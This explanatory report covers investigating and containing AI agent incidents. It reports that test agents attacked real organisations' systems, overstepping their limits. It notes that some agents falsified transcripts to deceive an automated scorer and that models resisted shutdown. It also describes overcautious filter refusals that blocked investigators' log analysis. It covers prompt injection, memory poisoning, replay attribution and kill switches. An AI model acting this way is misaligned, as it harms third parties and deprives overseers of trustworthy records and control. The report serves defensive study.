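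Most of the 17,600 actions failed, which made the few successful ones harder to find. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes Hugging Face on having to connect "thousands of low-signal events" while the agents kept trying new routes. The clerk in the payment example has the opposite problem, with only a short list of transactions that all succeeded.

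### The models that refused to analyse the evidence

Hugging Face wanted AI to read the logs because reconstructing so many actions by hand was impractical. It first sent the logs to leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

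The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, where no outside provider can block a request. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving Hugging Face's systems. The company says the analysis then took hours instead of days.

The model helped decode data that the agents had disguised. A simple search of the logs had found only a quarter of the secrets the team eventually recovered. This matters for containment, because a company can't replace a stolen key if it doesn't know the attacker has it. The refusals probably delayed the investigation more than they delayed the first shutdown, since Hugging Face ran into them when it began to analyse the logs.

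Even a well-made filter can block investigators. Siddik (2026), in *Cyber-Capable AI Agents*, points out that an investigator and an attacker may submit exactly the same material. A filter that judges only the material has to block both or help both. Hugging Face advises companies to choose a capable model that they can run themselves, and to vet it and have it ready before an incident, but it doesn't argue against filters. A provider can also check in advance who the responders are and give them wider access. OpenAI added Hugging Face to such a programme only after the attack.

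A model that agrees to help can still be unreliable. Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol read most of the evidence for them, although it was one of the two models involved in the attack. They used about $400,000 of computing credits in six days. The model made mistakes that they didn't catch for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They saw no sign that it had lied, but couldn't rule it out.

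The transcripts weren't fully trustworthy either. In about 7% of them, an agent had falsified part of the record, for example by making it show a different command from the one that ran. All the cases found were small trials, and the agents' stated aim was to deceive the automatic scorer, not people. But OpenAI says none of the attempts it saw affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive. The two statements are hard to reconcile, and a company investigating its own agent would be wise to use records the agent can't alter.

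### What neither company could know alone

On 16 July, Hugging Face knew in detail what the intruder had done but not who it was. It suggested that the attacker was using either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had defeated or an unrestricted open-weight model. It had no reason to suspect a developer's internal test. Its evidence did contain a clue, the name of an OpenAI server, but OpenAI's report mentions this only as something OpenAI learned on 20 July. It isn't clear when Hugging Face noticed the name or understood what it meant.

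OpenAI had the agents' transcripts but didn't know that anyone needed to read them. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. The exchange on 20 July was far more productive because it concerned specific evidence. OpenAI's responders had found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials because its intruder had taken them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, describes this as when OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible.

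OpenAI's later technical report shows that its security team discovered the attack on OpenAI's own systems, and that Hugging Face's answers helped the team connect that attack to the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's first public statement gave the impression that the team had discovered the break-in itself, because right after describing it, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally".

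A company that suspects an AI agent is attacking it should therefore contact the likely model providers before it knows the source. It should send details they can search for, such as server names, affected accounts and exact times, because neither side may learn much from a general enquiry like the one on 17 July. The provider should search its own tests as well as its customers' accounts. If the two companies had compared evidence on 13 July, OpenAI might have stopped the tests before the attack on its own systems six days later.

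A provider's help has limits. If an attacker runs an open-weight model privately, the model's developer has no record of what it did. A provider that turns out to be the source of the attack also has an interest in how people describe the incident, so the victim should secure its own evidence first, as Hugging Face did. In the payment example, the model's provider might help establish what text the agent received, but it couldn't tell whether the new bank details belonged to the supplier.

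Other companies may hold part of the evidence too, and early statements about them can be wrong. The agents' outside base ran on the cloud platform Modal, and early reports said the agents had accessed Modal's systems. Hugging Face later clarified that Modal's infrastructure was intact and that a Modal customer had left a program open to the public.

### Similar incidents at Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute

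OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had checked more than 141,000 test runs, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The test environment had been connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding with a testing partner, Irregular.

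These models didn't have to break out of anything. Their operator had also told them to break into another machine, in what the prompt described as an offline simulation. They carried out that kind of attack, but against real targets, so "uninstructed" describes them less well than it describes OpenAI's agents.

Fortune (2026) reports that the earliest of these incidents dated from April and that two of the three organisations noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. Three cases are far too few to give a detection rate, but these two are examples of the unnoticed intrusions that incident counts miss.

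The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July. In 10 of 122 test runs, agents had acted against real people or organisations on the internet, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so this wasn't an escape either. *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026) quotes AISI's finding that the activity began on 25 July and that the attempts failed, with no known harm.

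AISI declared a security incident and began investigating within an hour of the discovery, according to Cyber Daily's *Oh no, not again* (2026). OpenAI's staff, by contrast, had let a test continue after the alert on 27 June. But AISI already knew what had happened at Hugging Face, because OpenAI had disclosed it a week earlier.

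## How can responders tell a hijacked agent from one that failed on its own?

Responders can rarely tell from the log alone whether an attacker steered an agent. They learn more by tracing the harmful action back to the text that prompted it, then rerunning the task without that text. If the behaviour disappears, the text probably caused it. To find out whether somebody planted the text in order to steal, responders usually need evidence from outside the agent, for example from the supplier or the bank.

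*Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (2026) calls an agent hijacked when content it processes in ordinary work makes it act outside its assigned task. Investigators therefore need to compare what the agent did with the task it was given. The definition does not cover someone using a stolen key. To check for that, responders can match every payment order against the tool calls in the agent's own records. An order with no matching call probably did not come from the agent.

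### The evidence to secure first

| Evidence | What it can show | How a company can lose it |
|---|---|---|
| The full text the model received, including its instructions | Whether anything in it asked for the new bank details | Some systems never store it, and a restart clears working memory |
| Retrieved documents and emails, in the version the agent read | Who supplied the text and when it arrived | Somebody edits the original, or a rollback restores an older copy |
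| The agent's memory | Whether an earlier session left a false note | A rollback removes the note, or the agent rewrites it |
| Tool calls and the replies to them | What the agent did and what it had learnt before each step | Automatic clean-up, which a restart can trigger |
| Credentials and access records | Whether an order came from the agent's machine or from someone else with its key | The records expire |
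| Approvals and the permission rules in force | Whether a person agreed, and which rule let the action through | A new rule overwrites the old one |
| Versions of the model, settings and tools | What changed before the incident, and what a replay needs | An update or rollback replaces them |

*Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) shows how quickly some of this evidence can disappear. Gruber and Hilgert installed the assistant OpenClaw on a test machine and compared copies of the disk from before and after each task they gave it. Each time OpenClaw starts, it deletes runtime logs more than 24 hours old. If the accounts-payable agent worked this way, an immediate restart at 14:00 would leave the noon logs intact but could delete those from the day last week when somebody planted a false note. OpenClaw also keeps a register of the helper agents it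 creates, and by default the entries can expire after 60 minutes. With the same default, the accounts-payable agent's noon entries could be gone before the clerk noticed anything.

Conversation transcripts last longer, and when a user deletes one, OpenClaw only renames it. But OpenClaw never stores the exact text it assembles for the model, so investigators have to approximate it from transcripts, memory files and old copies of the settings. Gruber and Hilgert studied only one version of one product, so a company needs to find out before an incident what its own agents keep.

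The company has to store the text an agent recalls as well as the fact that it retrieved something, because even a complete list of operations may not show where a malicious rule came from. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) describes two hijacked sessions with identical logs, in which the agent recalled a fact, drafted an email and sent it. The agent had recalled a poisoned rule in one session and something harmless in the other, where the malicious rule had come from elsewhere. Only the recalled text distinguishes the two sessions.

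*Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer* (Goli, 2026) recommends recording why the system allowed each action, along with the policy version and any human approval. A written policy of minimal access doesn't prove that the agent had minimal access at the time of the incident.

Somebody may also have tampered with the records. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording model calls, tool calls, messages, memory writes and delegated tasks outside the agent's reach, and numbering the entries so that a deletion leaves a visible gap. The researchers haven't tested this design in a company. A simpler measure is to run several independent monitoring systems, so that staff can check the agent's reports against other logs. The six agencies' guidance on agents calls for this, according to TechInformed.

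Responders should copy the disk, the memory store and the settings before anyone restarts or restores the agent. If the agent has to stop at once, suspending it or blocking its payment tool preserves more evidence than restarting it.

Responders learn little about the cause when a restart appears to fix the problem. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026) sorts attacks by where they persist. An injected prompt usually lasts for one session, so a restart removes it just as it would clear a glitch. Poisoned memory, stolen tokens and compromised software updates survive a restart, so the payments could begin again days later.

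### Tracing the instruction to its source

An agent often goes wrong at an earlier step than the one that does the damage. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives the example of a support agent that reads a planted instruction in a customer's message, decides to obey it and then issues a refund. The refund only carries out that decision. In the payment example, responders should likewise start with what the agent read before it changed the bank details.

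*AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that automatically distinguishes a hijacked agent from one that failed on its own. The tool takes the part of the log between the user's request and the harmful action, and uses the agent's recorded reasoning to link each tool call to the information behind it. It then works out what the request authorised, including sensible preparation such as finding a file before sending it. It marks any step with an unauthorised action, a wrong target or a broken condition, and traces the marked steps backwards. If they lead back to outside content, such as a web page or an email, the tool reports an injection. Otherwise it doesn't, because the agent may have misunderstood the task or made an error.

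The researchers mixed 600 logs of successful attacks with 9,000 ordinary tool calls. The tool recognised 97% of the attacks and, in 94%, found the exact line where the planted text had entered. In a separate comparison on 100 attacks, it found the line in 94%, compared with 76% for the best of seven other methods and 70% for the coding agent Codex, which only read the logs.

All 600 logs contained a successful attack, so the test measured how well the tool finds a malicious instruction that is known to be there, not whether it can tell if there was one. The researchers also ran part of the tool on 100 logs without an attack, and it wrongly flagged 13 of 369 legitimate steps (3.5%). But they didn't run the final stage on those logs, so the study doesn't show how often the tool would blame an outsider for an agent's own mistake. The agents did make such mistakes, straying from their tasks in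 another 25 steps with no attacker present.

The tool also needs records of the agent's reasoning. When the researchers linked tool calls only by their order in time, accuracy fell from 91% to 74%. The payment example would also be difficult for a tool of this kind, because the agent's job includes keeping bank details current, and a change requested from what looks like a supplier's address may count as authorised. The tool would probably catch it only if the company had also specified how the agent must confirm such requests.

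Earlier tools score each passage of text by its influence on the output. *TracLLM* (2025) describes a simple version that removes one passage at a time and measures how much less likely the model becomes to produce the same output. *AttnTrace* (2025) reports high precision in tracing harmful actions to malicious text in an agent's memory. However, *PIShield* (2025) points out that investigators must establish that malicious text influenced the output before using such tools. A high score isn't evidence of an attack, because some passage will have the most influence even in a run without an attack.

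A trace may also fail to show what needs fixing. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) describes a research assistant that produced a report with false information. Its log was enough to rule out a fabrication by the model or a doctored web page, which left a poisoned knowledge base as the cause. But the log didn't show which of 1,518 candidate parts of the program had let the bad file in. The paper's tool found the responsible part in all eight attack incidents studied, across five applications. The tool covers only applications whose code sets the order of the steps, which excludes agents that choose their next action themselves.

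### Replaying the task with and without the suspect content

In a replay, responders return the agent to the moment before the suspect step and let it continue. They run the replay several times with the suspect email and several times without it, changing nothing else. The tools have to return recorded replies so that no replay makes a real payment. According to Sardianos and colleagues, a faithful replay also needs the exact version of the model and the settings that control its randomness. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) recommends holding all earlier steps fixed, because a rerun of the whole task may take a different path for reasons unrelated to the email.

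One replay proves little, because a model can respond differently to the same text. Shah notes that models hosted by a provider vary even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness. Suppose the agent would change the bank details in 60% of runs whether or not it saw the email. If responders ran one replay with the email and one without, there would be a 24% chance (0.6 × 0.4) that the change appeared only in the first, leading them to wrongly blame the email. If the change instead appeared in 17 of 20 replays with the email and 1 of 20 without it, a difference that large would very rarely arise by chance.

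Real test data show the same instability. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) ran agents in a simulated back office that handled refunds, product recalls and damaged stock. They collected 78 failures on tasks that the agent had failed in at least two of three fresh attempts. When they replayed each failure five times without changing anything, the agent still succeeded at least twice in 16 of the 78 cases.

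Canale and Soulis therefore compare every correction with a control, in which the agent repeats its original action and continues from there. They asked 13 AI models to find a single action that would rescue each of the remaining 62 failures. The best model raised the success rate by 51 percentage points over the control, and there were five failures that no model could repair. None of these cases involved an attacker. A correction can also rescue a run without undoing the original cause, so the study is better evidence for using controls than for any model's ability to investigate failures.

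Replays can also be consistently wrong. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved a test program at 24 points and restored it from identical copies. Some of the program's tools failed at random. At a failure rate of 5%, the restored program behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases, and at 20% it did so in 20. Yet five copies restored from the same point always agreed with one another. The saved copy had left out the program's position in its sequence of random numbers, and saving that too removed the differences. The test didn't include an AI model, so the effect on an agent's decisions is unknown. Still, responders should first check that an unedited replay reproduces the incident, because replays can agree with one another without matching what happened.

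Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *The Misattribution Gap*, provide the most direct evidence that replays can reveal causes that log analysis misses. They planted documents that looked like company policy in a knowledge store shared by several agents, and the agents then put forbidden customer or patient identifiers into reports. In 64 cases of confirmed harm, one log-analysis method attributed the harm to the model every time, a second did so in half the cases, and a third was inconclusive in all of them.

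The researchers then removed stored entries one at a time, reran the task and took a majority vote of the results. This identified the planted document in 21 of 24 usable attack scenarios. In the other three, the model kept including the identifiers after the document was removed, because it had picked up the pattern from accumulated medical records. The method raised no false alarms in 14 scenarios without an attack, but with so few cases the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 19%. Scenarios in which nothing goes wrong are also an easy test, because the method stops as soon as a rerun shows no harm. A harder test would use an agent that caused harm without being attacked.

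*DriftGuard* (2026) points out that testing retrieved memories by removing them one at a time takes a full replay for each memory. With 30 suspect entries and 20 repeats of each, that is 600 runs. Ahad and colleagues save time by starting with the entries that the agents retrieve most often. Removing single entries can still fail when an attack is built from fragments that are harmless on their own, a type of attack *DriftGuard* also describes. According to *MemoryDojo* (2026), an agent may also copy poisoned content into new memories, after which removing the original may change nothing.

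Replays can test other causes too. Responders can swap in a different model while keeping the documents the same, and if the payments stop, they should suspect a backdoor or a fault in the original model. They can also replace the employee's spreadsheet with a corrected one to test whether errors in it led to the payments.

### Why the agent's own explanation is weak evidence

Asking the agent why it changed the bank details takes seconds, and the answer may point to a document worth checking. But as with PocketOS, the model composes its explanation afterwards from whatever is in its context. Sardianos and colleagues treat such accounts as something for investigators to explain, not as testimony.

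Reasoning that the agent recorded before it acted is more useful. In 59 of 65 tests by Ahad and colleagues, the agent cited the planted document as its authority and then followed the document's instructions. That model's full reasoning was available, but Gruber and Hilgert note that providers of leading models often release only a summary, and that models frequently leave out the cues that shaped their answers. An email mentioned in the recorded reasoning is a good candidate for the next replay, but responders can't rule out an email just because the reasoning omits it.

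### Other agents, recent changes and the money

Next, responders should search the company's other agents for the same sender, bank account, wording or tool. If two agents with unrelated jobs have switched payments for different suppliers to the same new account, an attack is much more likely. If several agents began to make different mistakes after the same model update, the update is the more likely cause. A repeated pattern alone doesn't show an attack. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recounts that the three incidents Anthropic found in its past tests involved six runs and three different models, and that the common factor was accidental internet access.

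Responders should also list what changed shortly before the first bad action, including any changes to the model, its instructions, its permissions, connected tools and supplier files. Comparing old copies of the settings shows what changed between their dates. Responders can then replay the incident with a change undone to test whether it mattered. An attacker can make changes too, so responders need to know who made each one and why.

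Finance should find out who received the money. This can start immediately because it doesn't depend on the agent's records. If 24 suppliers' details now point to one unfamiliar account, an innocent mix-up is hard to imagine. If the payments went to accounts that the suppliers used years ago, the agent probably took the details from an old file. If each supplier received the payment meant for the next one on the list, somebody probably misaligned the rows in a spreadsheet.

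Finance should also call the suppliers on phone numbers from old contracts, since a thief may have supplied the number in the email. If a supplier denies sending the request, that is more informative than another hundred replays would be. Tracing the money doesn't always show whether there was an attack, because a stranger can gain from a mistyped account number and an attacker who wants to cause disruption may gain no money.

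### Combining the evidence with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule shows how far each finding should shift the team's opinion. It is easiest to use with odds:

*new odds = old odds × (chance of the finding if there was an attacker ÷ chance of the finding if there wasn't)*

All the figures here are invented. Suppose the team starts with a 20% chance of an attacker, or odds of 1 to 4. This is a judgement, because published counts of incidents are too unreliable to supply the figure. Responders then find an outside email that asked for the bank changes. They think such an email would turn up in 80% of attacks and 10% of other cases, so it is 8 times as likely in an attack. Multiplying the odds by 8 gives 8 to 4, or 2 to 1, which is about a 67% chance of an attacker.

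They then run the replays, and the behaviour disappears when the email is removed. If that result is 10 times more likely when an agent has been hijacked than when it has failed on its own, the odds of an attack rise to 20 to 1, or about 95%.

Multiplying by 8 and then by 10 assumes that the two findings are independent given the cause. Among attacks, knowing about the email must not change the chance of this replay result, and the same must hold among innocent cases. That assumption is doubtful here. If a genuine supplier sends an email with the wrong account number and the agent acts on it, the changes will also vanish when the email is removed, because the replay tests whether the email mattered, not whether its sender was honest.

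The team should therefore ask how much likelier the replay result is under attack *among cases that already contain such an email*. If the answer is 2, the odds are 4 to 1 and the chance is 80%. If the replay result is equally likely either way, the chance stays at 67%. The starting figure matters too:

| Starting chance of an attacker | After the email (× 8) | After replays, if independent (× 10) | After replays, if they overlap with the email (× 2) |
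|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | 81% | 46% |
| 20% | 67% | 95% | 80% |
| 40% | 84% | 98% | 91% |

The same caution applies to other findings. If the agent says the email persuaded it, that largely repeats evidence the team already has, so the team shouldn't multiply by a third factor. If the supplier denies by phone that it sent the email, that would add much more, because the denial comes from a separate source and bears directly on the sender's honesty.

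### What would justify closing the search for an attacker

Suppose the email is there, but the replays find no content whose removal changes the agent's behaviour. Ahad and colleagues' method missed 3 of 24 real attacks, or 12.5%. If it never raised a false alarm, finding nothing would be 8 times as likely without an attacker as with one. The odds of an attacker would then fall from 2:1 to 1:4, which brings the chance back to 20%.

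Even that is optimistic for most companies, because the planted document was still in the store when the researchers looked. If a rollback has deleted it, or the logs have expired, responders who replay the incident will probably find nothing whether or not there was an attack, so the result should hardly change their estimate of the odds of an attack. Sardianos and colleagues would report such a result as "no cause found" within a stated limit of the search, and "never exoneration".

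Memory that looks clean is weak evidence that an agent wasn't hijacked. Some systems attach a digital signature to each memory entry. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) explains that the signature proves only that an authorised component wrote the entry. If an attacker has taken over that component, false entries will have valid signatures.

The company has better grounds for closing the search when it has found an innocent cause and tested it. In the payment example, the agent would make the same 24 changes in most replays with the faulty spreadsheet and no outside email, and would stop making them when responders corrected the spreadsheet. The employee would confirm making the error, and the file's history would show that nobody else had edited it. The misaligned rows would explain where the money went. Access records for the whole period would show no unexplained use of the agent's key,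 and a search of the other agents would find nothing similar.

If some of this is missing, the company should record the cause as undetermined, keep the evidence, and write down what would reopen the case, such as a second supplier reporting the same bank account.

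## How fast must the agent be stopped and senior people told?

A company can decide whether to stop an agent before it knows who caused the harm, by comparing the likely loss from letting the agent run with the cost of stopping it. In the payment example, stopping is cheaper once the chance of more wrong payments passes about 4%. If the company can tolerate a loss of $120,000, it has 15 minutes from the first wrong payment to act. That is too short for a meeting, so a machine or someone on duty has to block the payments, and senior people have to hear about it afterwards.

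### When stopping is cheaper than waiting

Let *p* be the chance that the agent's further actions are harmful, from any cause. Let *L* be the hourly loss if they are, and *C* the hourly cost of stopping. Letting the agent run costs *p* × *L* an hour on average, so the company should stop it when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, or:

*p > C ÷ L*

The accounts-payable agent sends $40,000 every five minutes, so *L* is $480,000. Running without it costs $20,000 an hour. The threshold is 20,000 ÷ 480,000, or about 4%.

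The team can tell that *p* is above 4% without knowing the cause. Suppose the chance that the wrong payments continue is 90% if an attacker is steering the agent, 80% if the agent is failing on its own and 50% if an employee gave it a faulty file. Then *p* is the average of these figures, weighted by how likely each cause is, so it must lie between 50% and 90%. Replays and calls to suppliers might raise the team's estimate of the chance that an attacker is responsible from 20% to 95%, but they wouldn't change the decision to stop the agent.

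Waiting for evidence about the cause is worthwhile when different causes need different responses. *Gather or Act?* (Ruzbahani, 2026) gives the example of a chemical plant whose sensor readings have frozen. Either a network link has failed, which takes about 40 minutes to repair, or a module has frozen, which takes about an hour to replace. The wrong repair leaves the plant drifting towards a shutdown, but a two-minute test would show which repair is needed.

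In Ruzbahani's simulations, gathering evidence first was the best choice in 15.5% of the decisions where the two causes looked alike. In a harder set of cases with no backup channel, it was best in 33.1%. All the simulated incidents were faults, with no attacker forging evidence, but Ruzbahani argues that the decision has the same structure whether or not somebody intended the harm. Blocking the payments limits the loss whether the cause is a poisoned memory or a faulty spreadsheet, but the two need different repairs, so the company will face this kind of choice when it repairs the agent.

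### Intrusion response as an optimal stopping problem

In an optimal stopping problem, someone must choose the best time to act when waiting brings more information but also more harm. *Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping* (Hammar and Stadler, 2021) applies this idea to a defender who runs an online service. Every 30 seconds, the defender counts security alerts and login attempts and updates the estimated chance of an intrusion. The defender can take three measures in a fixed order: revoke users' certificates, block suspicious addresses, and block all outside traffic, which also cuts off customers.

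Hammar and Stadler proved that when only one measure is available, the best policy is to use it once the estimated chance of an intrusion passes a threshold. When there are several, and alerts relate to intrusions in a certain way, each measure requires at least as high a chance as the one before it, so the full block requires the strongest evidence. In tests on a replica of a company network, the policies their software learned prevented nearly all intrusions, but were more likely to act too early when the attacker was stealthy.

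The simulated attackers followed a script and didn't react to the defender. *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers* (2023) covers attackers who adapt. Hammar and Stadler's model also has only two possibilities, an intrusion or none, so a company that used it unchanged would ignore the possibility that the agent failed on its own. Defining *p* as the chance of harm from any cause avoids this.

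*From Reconnaissance to Response* (Hossain and Calboreanu, 2026) uses nearly the same formula as above, with figures based on the 2023 attacks on the casino companies MGM Resorts and Caesars Entertainment. Dividing a containment cost of $15 million by an expected loss of $68.4 million gives a threshold of 21.9%. In the paper's example, a single strong alert raises the chance of an attack from 2% to about 38%, which is above the threshold and therefore enough to isolate the network.

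The formula is more useful than that result. The $15 million is the estimated ransom that Caesars paid, which is a poor estimate of what isolating a network would cost. The loss figure also appears to double-count the chance that an attack succeeds. If isolation cost $45 million, the threshold would be 66%, so a company has to work out its own figures.

### What the simple rule omits

The rule leaves out money the company can get back. If the bank could recover half of the wrong payments, *L* would fall to $240,000 and the threshold would rise to 8%. The rule also leaves out the cost of restarting. If a restart cost $28,000 and the stop lasted an hour, stopping would cost $48,000. Together, these changes would raise the threshold to 20%, still well below the 50% to 90% in the example.

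Harm that staff can easily undo may not justify stopping the agent. *A Markov Decision Process Model for Intrusion Tolerance Problems* (2025) finds that a defender who can reliably reset a system can often do best by waiting before resetting it, if the attack is slow and does no damage while under way. An agent that mislabels support tickets may come close to meeting these conditions, but a payment to a thief doesn't, because resetting the company's systems won't bring the money back.

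Stopping can also be hard to undo, which is a reason to wait for more evidence. In Hammar and Stadler's model, the last measure ends the service for good. If there were only one measure and only the next 30 seconds counted, then by their figures acting would be worthwhile at about a 4% chance of an attack. Yet when they tuned an older method that uses a single fixed threshold, they settled on 75%. The threshold is probably higher partly because a false alarm in their model loses all future service. A company that can restart its agent within minutes should stay closer to the simple rule.

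*C* may also change over time. An hour without supplier payments may hardly matter, but three days could stop deliveries. Some harm is hard to express in money, particularly if the agent books medical appointments or controls equipment, because stopping it could hurt people. An attacker may also notice the stop and start using another stolen key.

### How much time the company has

The time limit is the loss the company can tolerate divided by the hourly loss. In the example, $120,000 ÷ $480,000 per hour is 15 minutes. The agent made its first wrong payment at 12:00, so the time ran out at 12:15, after three payments. When the clerk noticed at 14:00, the company had lost eight times the tolerable amount.

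At that point each further minute costs $8,000. Replacing a half-hour meeting with a five-minute call would save $200,000. Noticing the problem at 12:15 instead of 14:00 would have saved $840,000, so the company should put most of its effort into detecting problems faster.

The clock should therefore start at the first harmful action, not the first alert. *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (2025) measures response time from the attack to the first defensive action, and notes that a delay of a few minutes can be enough for ransomware to encrypt systems or spread. A team that measured only from the clerk's discovery could report an excellent response time of five minutes despite a loss of $1 million.

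People are unlikely to spot three routine-looking payments, discuss them and act within 15 minutes. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) proposes limits on how much an agent can spend and how many changes it can make in a given period. It also proposes a circuit breaker that automatically cuts the agent off after repeated failures or refused requests and hands the problem to a person. A breaker that counted only failures wouldn't have helped here, because every payment succeeded. A limit of $120,000 on payments to recently changed accounts would have blocked the fourth payment at 12:15, even if nobody had noticed anything wrong.

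The limit shouldn't reset automatically every hour, because an attacker could then take $120,000 an hour all day without exceeding it. A person should have to check the payments before resetting it.

### How many companies could stop an agent in time

ISACA (2026), a professional association for IT audit and security staff, polled more than 3,400 people in those fields. 56% didn't know how quickly they could halt an AI system because of a security incident, 32% believed they could do it within 60 minutes, and 7% said it would take longer.

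ISACA reports that only 12% of respondents said their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems and tested it regularly. In ISACA's full results, 39% didn't know whether their organisation had a documented process.

These answers are respondents' beliefs, not measured times. Someone who doesn't know how to halt a system may have a colleague who does, and the question covered all AI systems, not just agents. ISACA also sells AI training and qualifications, so it benefits if companies feel unprepared. But even if everyone who answered "within 60 minutes" was right, the results are not reassuring, because an hour costs $480,000 in the payment example, four times the tolerable loss.

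### Graded containment

A company can often block the harmful action without stopping everything the agent does. In *AGENTSAFE*, Khan, Joyce and Habiba (2025) propose a series of steps: slow the agent's tool calls, pause it, cut it off from sensitive resources and, in critical cases, shut it down permanently. The agent can also switch to a read-only mode, where it can look things up but not change anything. They haven't tested the design, but the payment example shows why several options are useful.

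| Measure | What it stops | What it can miss | Effect on the business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold payments to recently changed accounts | The noon payments, whoever ordered them | Payments to accounts changed earlier, and damage to other records | Some genuine suppliers wait |
| Remove the agent's write access | Payments and record changes made through its account | Theft of data that the agent can read | Staff make the changes by hand |
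| Isolate the session | A task steered by a planted email | Poisoned memory and other sessions | Work in that session waits |
| Revoke shared credentials | A thief using the stolen key | Sessions that are already open, and other stolen keys | Every agent that uses the key stops |
| Shut the agent down | Everything the agent itself does | A thief who sends orders with its key | $20,000 an hour |

Shutting down the agent is the most drastic measure, but it may not stop all the harm. If a thief is sending payment orders with a stolen key, those orders will continue after the agent is off. A hold in the payment system blocks them as well as the agent's own orders. Responders who don't know the cause should therefore start where the harm occurs, in this case the payment system.

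They also shouldn't rely on telling the agent to stop. *The Law of Stop* (2026) cites experiments in which most models became more likely to resist shutdown when their standing instructions told them to allow it. Revoking a credential or cutting a connection works regardless of what the model outputs.

A cheap hold is justified on very little evidence. If it costs $1,000 an hour and prevents 95% of the loss, or $456,000, it is worthwhile when *p* is above about 0.2%. Shutting the agent down as well would cost another $19,000 to prevent the remaining $24,000, which is worthwhile only if *p* is above 79%. If the hold prevented only 90% of the loss, $48,000 would remain, and the threshold for a shutdown would fall to 40%. When a hold is available, it may therefore be better than either of the options compared at the start of this section, a full stop and no action.

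Companies need to check the technical steps for stopping an agent in advance. The FBI's *Decide Before the Warning Arrives*, a guide for organisations facing automated attacks, warns that blocking new sign-ins may leave existing sessions open. A company with many agents may also need to stop a group of them at once. *The CASE Framework* (2026) recommends separate switches for stopping one group of agents and for stopping all of them. It also recommends drills every three months in which staff record how long each switch takes.

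### Accidental and adversarial loss of control

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) makes the response depend on the type of incident. The paper covers only catastrophes in which AI systems escape everyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. In an accidental case, control fails for structural reasons, such as many agents interacting faster than people can supervise them. In an adversarial case, the AI system intentionally works against human control. The adversary is therefore the AI system itself, not an outside attacker as in "adversarial control".

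For accidental cases, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers that people can reset quickly, similar to those that halt a falling stock market or shut down a nuclear reactor. Adversarial cases call for escalation in steps, each approved by a higher level of authority. Responders keep every step in place until they have verified that the threat is gone, because the system may adapt or wait for them to relax.

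The framework uses three severity classes to set how far the response can go. Class 0 allows measures up to shutting down a single facility, Class 1 allows restrictions on critical infrastructure such as networks, and Class 2 allows shutting down infrastructure such as power across wide areas. The framework is meant for incidents far larger than a misdirected supplier payment.

At 14:00, the company doesn't yet know the cause, so it can't use that to choose between the two approaches. Gruetzemacher leaves the problem of verifying what has happened outside the paper's scope. But the company can combine the approaches by applying the first block automatically, as a circuit breaker would, and lifting it as slowly as if it faced an adversary. If the cause is an innocent spreadsheet error, the agent will stay restricted for longer than necessary. But if the cause is poisoned memory or a stolen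 key, a quick reset could let the payments begin again.

Gruetzemacher also recommends that systems restart in a "safe mode" while people check them. In the payment example, the agent could prepare payments for a person to approve. If the circuit breaker fails, it should leave the agent disconnected.

### Published times and the evidence behind them

Official guidance calls for companies to prepare for fast containment but sets no time limit. CISA's alert from the start of December, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), covers tools in which AI agents carry out parts of a cyberattack. CISA says these tools use familiar techniques at greater speed and scale, and that it has responded to numerous incidents involving them at US government bodies and critical infrastructure organisations.

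In an alert, CISA tells organisations to name the people who may carry out containment, and to approve and test the actions beforehand. It also recommends that they practise collecting evidence quickly. Eddy (2026), in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*, presents this as a demand for speed, but the alert sets no time limit. The alert is about attackers' AI tools, not a company's own agents, but the advice on approving actions in advance applies to both, because an agent with valid permissions can do damage just as quickly as an intruder.

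According to *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026), the FBI's guide is part of a programme called Countershift, which the FBI's director promoted on 1 December. The guide gives several measured speeds, mostly from security companies. They appear below with other published times.

| Time | What it refers to | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| 200 milliseconds | Halting a medical agent that opens records without consent, from Khan and colleagues | An illustration |
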